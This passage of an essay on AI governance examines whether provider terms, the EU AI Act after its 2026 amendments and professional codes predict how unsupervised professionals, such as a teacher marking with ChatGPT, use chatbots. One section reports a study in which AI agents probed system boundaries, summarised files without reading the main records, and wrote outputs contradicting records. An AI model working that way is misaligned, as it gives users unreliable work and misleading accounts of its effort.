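These policies change often. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, dates Anthropic's current policy to 12 November 2026. In an earlier update, Anthropic said its high-risk requirements applied only when the model's output was consumer-facing. The requirements now apply to anyone who uses its products to make a high-risk recommendation.

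Developers also build limits into their products. They train models to refuse some requests, and they run filters that block certain outputs while the user is typing or reading. These limits work the same way whether or not the user's employer has a policy.

### The EU AI Act after the 2026 amendments

The EU's AI Act divides most duties between the provider, which develops an AI system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it professionally. Most of the duties relevant here apply only to high-risk systems. An annex to the Act lists high-risk uses, which in education include deciding admissions, evaluating learning outcomes and detecting cheating in tests. In public services, they include deciding on a public authority's behalf who is eligible for essential benefits.

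Digital Watch's *AI education guidelines updated by European Commission* reports that the Commission's advice to educators describes some grading systems as potentially high-risk. The EU AI Act makes exceptions, such as for systems that only improve work a person has already finished. Asking a chatbot to polish comments a teacher has written is therefore less likely to count as high-risk than asking it for a mark.

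The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out what the deployer of a high-risk system must do. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system, stop using it if it appears dangerous, and keep any automatic logs it controls for at least six months. If the system helps to make decisions about people, the deployer must tell them that it is being used. A public authority may use only systems registered in an EU database.

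None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed them through an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the annex, including those in education and public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. The reasons in the amendment's preamble include late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. Some systems intended for public authorities may have until August 2030, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

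National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns organisations not to treat the amendment as a general pause. The duty on AI literacy, meaning the skills and knowledge to use AI with an awareness of its risks, already applies, though the amendment weakened it. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that deployers used to have to ensure "a sufficient level" of AI literacy among their staff, as far as they could. They now have to take measures to support its development, but need not guarantee any particular level. A school could probably comply by offering a short course, even if it never told teachers which tools they may use.

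The best-known American laws on advanced AI are California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. Both regulate the large companies that develop the most capable models, and both aim mainly at severe risks. In SB 53, these are events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Neither law sets rules for how a teacher or a hospital uses a chatbot, so evidence about frontline professionals is of little use in judging whether they work.

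### A teacher who copies a chatbot's marks

Suppose a teacher at a state school in the EU has 30 essays to mark and no AI policy to consult. She pastes them into her personal ChatGPT account, asks for a mark out of 20 for each, glances at the results and enters them in the school's records.

A teacher who has ChatGPT mark students' work and only glances at the list of marks has probably broken OpenAI's rules. OpenAI's *How can ChatGPT be used for assessment and feedback?* allows teachers to use the model as an aid but requires them to make the final decision using their own judgement. A glance hardly meets that requirement, though the teacher could say in good faith that she had looked at every mark.

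A more careful teacher might also be breaking the rules. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use*, which cover personal accounts, forbid using output about a person for any purpose that could have a legal or material impact on them. The terms list educational decisions as an example and make no exception for output that someone has reviewed. The mark on one essay may have no material impact, but a year of such marks may decide which class a pupil joins. The terms also forbid presenting the chatbot's output as human work, so the teacher should not return its comments as her own.

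The same terms apply in Britain and also mention medical decisions. Read literally, they forbid a GP with a personal account from using ChatGPT's output about a patient to choose a treatment, even if the GP has checked it carefully. The usage policy seems to allow this if a human reviews the output.

A teacher account, where OpenAI offers one, would not remove the contradiction. OpenAI's *Teacher Access Terms* (2026) give "learning assessment" as an example of permitted use but repeat the ban on using output for educational decisions about a person. They also require the teacher to confirm that her school has authorised her to accept the terms on its behalf. OpenAI may check that she works at the school, but this does not establish that the school authorised her, and a school that has never discussed AI probably has not.

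A chatbot is unlikely to stop a teacher from having it grade essays she doesn't intend to read. Professors and schoolteachers already use chatbots to grade, and her request looks the same as one from a teacher who will read the essays.

The AI Act defines a deployer as a person or body that uses an AI system "under its authority", except in a personal, non-professional activity. Marking is professional work, so using a personal account does not exempt the teacher. The school seems the more natural deployer, since it employs her and issues the marks. But it did not choose ChatGPT, cannot control her account and doesn't know she uses it. The definition includes individuals, so a regulator could decide that the teacher is the deployer.

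Whether a use is high-risk under the EU's AI Act depends mainly on what the provider intended the system for, as shown by its instructions, advertising and technical documents. OpenAI's terms forbid using its services to make educational decisions about individuals, but its help page recommends ChatGPT for feedback on students' work and its teacher terms mention assessment. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a ban in the terms of service does not keep a system out of the high-risk category if the company otherwise promotes the banned use. The draft also counts a general-purpose system as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) thinks this may set a high bar for developers. The guidelines will not bind the courts even when final.

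If OpenAI did exclude marking clearly enough, the teacher or her school could even become responsible for documenting and assessing a system that neither of them built. Under the Act, a deployer that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk can take on the provider's duties. DLA Piper suggests that this may include a user who simply puts ChatGPT to a high-risk use. Lawmakers can hardly have wanted this outcome, and the Commission is preparing separate guidelines on the subject.

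Reading the essays carefully would make the marks fairer but would not change the classification. Freshfields, another law firm, points out that under the draft guidelines, human involvement does not by itself take a system out of the high-risk category. The Act requires human oversight for high-risk systems.

If ChatGPT counts as high-risk in this case, the deployer's duties will begin in December 2027. The table shows how they would apply.

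| Duty | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Follow the provider's instructions | OpenAI's terms appear to forbid the use |
| Give oversight to a trained person with authority and support | Only the teacher knows about the use, so she would be overseeing herself |
| Keep the automatic logs under the deployer's control | The conversation is in her personal account, outside the school's control |
| Tell the people affected | Pupils find out only if she tells them |
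| Use only registered systems, if the school is a public authority | The school cannot look up a tool it doesn't know about |

Data protection law already applies when a teacher pastes pupils' essays into an AI tool. In 2017, the EU's highest court ruled that a candidate's exam answers and the examiner's comments are personal data. A school is normally responsible for its pupils' data and needs a contract with any company that processes the data on its behalf. A teacher's personal account does not provide that contract, and OpenAI may also use what she pastes in to improve its models unless she opts out. Her most immediate legal problem is therefore sharing the essays, regardless of how she uses the marks.

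OpenAI has the teacher's conversation with the chatbot but not the school's records, so it cannot tell whether she changed any marks. The school might notice that she visited the website if she used its network, but it could learn more if she signed up with her school email address. OpenAI may then move her account into the school's business account, if there is one, and administrators could read everything in it. They could not do this if she used a private address. A regulator would probably hear about the case only if someone complained, and pupils who see only their mark and don't know about the chatbot have no reason to complain about it.

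### Why written safeguards do not describe practice

The example fits a more general argument:

1. The safeguards assume certain conditions of use, such as careful review by a qualified person.
2. If the employer has no AI policy, the worker decides whether those conditions are met.
3. Workers' decisions vary with their workload and resources.
4. Developers and lawmakers seldom see those decisions.

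If all this is true, we cannot tell from written safeguards how professionals use the tools. This does not mean that the safeguards fail or that most professionals are careless.

The policies and the law state the conditions that the safeguards assume. Some safeguards even assume that the employer has a policy. In its advice on safe use, OpenAI tells people who use ChatGPT at work that "your company's rules come first". This is sensible, but it doesn't help a teacher whose school has no rules. She could look to the AI Act instead, but it directs her school to follow the provider's instructions.

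For practice to match what was intended, several conditions usually have to hold at once. The political scientists Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky described this problem in *Implementation* (1973), their study of a federal jobs programme in Oakland, California. The government planned to spend about $23 million on public works and business loans to create some 3,000 jobs, mainly for unemployed members of minorities. Almost everyone supported the aim, but several years later few of the jobs existed. Pressman and Wildavsky counted 70 agreements that the programme needed. If each had an independent 95% chance of success, the chance of all 70 succeeding would be less than 3%.

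The calculation is too pessimistic, because it implies that hardly any large programme would ever succeed. In 1982, another political scientist, Elinor Bowen, pointed out that people can try again after a refusal and that one agreement often makes the next easier.

A teacher who marks with a chatbot has fewer conditions to meet. She has to know that human review is required, realise that it applies to marking, have time for it, read the essays and be willing to overrule the chatbot. If each condition held nine times out of ten, independently of the others, all five would hold 59% of the time. The share could be higher, up to 90%, if the conditions tend to hold together, as they probably do for a conscientious teacher. Bowen's point about second attempts is less reassuring here, because people rarely revisit a class mark once it is recorded.

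Workers do not have complete freedom to decide for themselves, because "meaningful review" is a standard that someone else has set. In Dworkin's terms, they exercise judgement in applying it. A social worker who spends two minutes on a complicated draft may be wrong to think she has reviewed it properly, but unless someone checks, her opinion determines what happens.

There is strong evidence that these decisions vary. For example, some social workers skimmed drafts from AI scribes, while others went through them line by line. The evidence that workload and resources cause the variation is weaker. It comes mostly from interviews, and some professionals hold back from using the tools because they dislike them. Whatever the cause, if some workers meet the conditions and others do not, nobody can tell from the conditions what a particular worker did.

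Developers and lawmakers have ways to find out how people use AI. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* help page describes automated systems and human reviewers that look for misuse, and OpenAI and Anthropic also monitor for violations. Under the AI Act, deployers will have to report serious incidents. But monitoring mainly detects misuse that is visible in a conversation, and employers cannot report incidents involving tools they don't know about.

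Employers can learn more about AI use by asking their staff, at least if they do not seem eager to punish it. Apolitical, a website for public servants, describes how Boston's city government surveyed its employees and found that about six in ten had tried generative AI and about one in four used it regularly at work. The city then offered a secure AI service so that staff would have less need for personal accounts. But an employer that knows how many people use AI still knows little about how carefully they check its output.

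Even if developers and lawmakers could see everything professionals did with AI, they would learn it from observation and not from the written rules. Their limited view makes those rules harder to correct.

### Rules kept apart from the work

An organisation that adopts a safeguard may have reasons not to check closely whether staff follow it. In 1977, the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations often adopt formal rules and structures because society expects them to, and that doing so earns them trust and money. But the rules may not suit the daily work, so organisations keep the two separate, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. These organisations avoid close inspection and assume that everyone is acting in good faith.

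Schools were one of Meyer and Rowan's main examples. A school can show that its teachers are certified and its pupils are in the correct grade, even though hardly anyone inspects what is taught. Weick called this weak connection between a school's rules and its classrooms "loose coupling", and Meyer and Rowan explained why a school might benefit from maintaining it.

The requirement for human review could easily become a rule that organisations cite without finding out whether anyone follows it. A council that buys an AI scribe can reassure the public by saying that a social worker checks every note. It has some reason not to measure how long the checks take, because it might find that they are too short, or that proper checks use up the time the scribe was meant to save. A developer may have a similar reason not to ask how many of its users meet its conditions for human review, since many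 of them pay for the product.

The theory fits a workplace without an AI policy less well, because there is no AI rule to keep separate from the work. It also does not show that anyone is cynical, since managers may sincerely believe that staff check every draft but never test that belief. Decoupling can also end. The sociologist Tim Hallett (2010) studied an American elementary school where a new principal began to enforce accountability rules that had previously had little effect in classrooms. Enforcing them changed practice but also caused turmoil among the teachers.

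### Limits that apply to every user

The most direct objection is that safeguards inside the model do not depend on the worker. If a chatbot refuses to help make a weapon, it also refuses in a school with no policy. The objection is right about dangers of this kind, and for them we may learn a good deal about how people can use a model from what its developer puts into it.

Technical safeguards work when the forbidden content appears in the request or the output. The EU's new ban on AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent relies on this. The preamble to the amendment lists measures that providers can take, such as training the model to refuse and filtering its output. A filter can recognise many such images, but it can't detect whether a teacher will copy a suggested mark without reading the essay. Developers could still do more. For example, a chatbot could ask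 a teacher to enter her own mark before it gave one, which would at least make her form an opinion first.

A model can also stay within its limits and still do poor work. In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) tested ten AI models as agents, programs that can open and write files on their own. They put each agent in a simulated public-service workplace, such as a hospital planning its nursing shifts, and gave it vague instructions or a simple task. The agents tested the system's boundaries in only 0.7% of their steps. But when asked to summarise the files in a folder, they produced something in 86% of runs and read the main records in only half.

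In a further test, the instruction was to look at the files and see what needed doing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked on at least one of the pending problems in 87% of its runs, far more often than the other models, but in 35% it wrote a file that contradicted the records. These rates are dated, since the models in the study are well behind the best current ones. Results also varied more between models than between different instructions to the same model. When workers pick their own tools, their choice therefore affects the quality of the work, even if every available product refuses the same dangerous requests.

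### Professional codes and privacy law

Another objection is that doctors, nurses and social workers already have binding duties, so the lack of an AI policy matters less than it seems. This is largely right about what they are allowed to do, because those duties apply whatever software they use.

Practice can vary even when everyone has the same duty. British GPs share a professional code but differ on whether to ask patients for consent before using an AI scribe. In the Victorian child protection case, privacy law let the regulator hold the department responsible afterwards but did not prevent the mistake.

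Codes and privacy laws are also written safeguards, so the same argument applies to them. They probably predict practice better than a chatbot's terms of service do, because professionals learn them in training and can lose a licence for breaking them.

### What developers can learn from usage logs

Developers can learn something about how people use their products from their records of millions of conversations. Anthropic's study of university educators, for example, showed how often they handed whole tasks to Claude, which few professors would have volunteered in an interview.

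The developer's records end when the user closes the chatbot. Suppose two teachers paste in the same 30 essays and ask for marks. One reads every essay and changes eight of the marks, and the other copies all 30 marks unchecked. If neither types anything more, their logs would be identical. The developer would know what each teacher had asked for, but not whether either had met its requirement for human review.

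A better study would recruit teachers who agreed to let researchers compare the chatbot's marks in the logs with those in the school's records, and a second marker would judge whether the teachers' changes were improvements. If a teacher left a mark unchanged, the comparison would not show how carefully she had read the essay. To test that, researchers would need to add some deliberately wrong marks before she saw them, with safeguards for the pupils. Volunteers would probably be more careful than usual, but researchers would still learn much more about how teachers review the chatbot's marks than they can from logs or interviews alone.

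Developers also have good reasons not to monitor professionals' use of their products too closely. A company that read every essay to check whether a teacher was using its chatbot properly would intrude on the privacy of the pupils its rules are meant to protect.

### When departing from the rules makes sense

Finally, practice may differ from the rules because the rules are wrong. A teacher who reads every essay and uses ChatGPT's mark as a second opinion may breach OpenAI's European terms, but she is following the advice on the company's help page, and her pupils may get fairer marks. The doctors in Lipsky's Veterans Administration example also departed from a rule's official purpose, apparently to give patients the care they needed.

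Wildavsky moved towards this view. In an essay added to a later edition of *Implementation*, he and Giandomenico Majone argued that policies evolve as people carry them out. Officials discover problems nobody could have foreseen and adjust both the methods and the goals. On this view, a difference between the plan and the result sometimes shows that people have learned something.

This is a good reason not to treat every departure from the rules as a failure, but it doesn't excuse departures such as skipping a check to save time. It also doesn't help anyone work out from the rules what professionals do in practice.

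Lawmakers can learn from useful adaptations only if they hear about them. The Commission plans to collect examples of AI use from providers and deployers, and the AI Act provides for a yearly review of the list of high-risk uses. A school that supplies its own marking tool could contribute its experience. A teacher who marks with a chatbot on her personal account may know more about where its marks go wrong, but to report this she would have to admit to using it.
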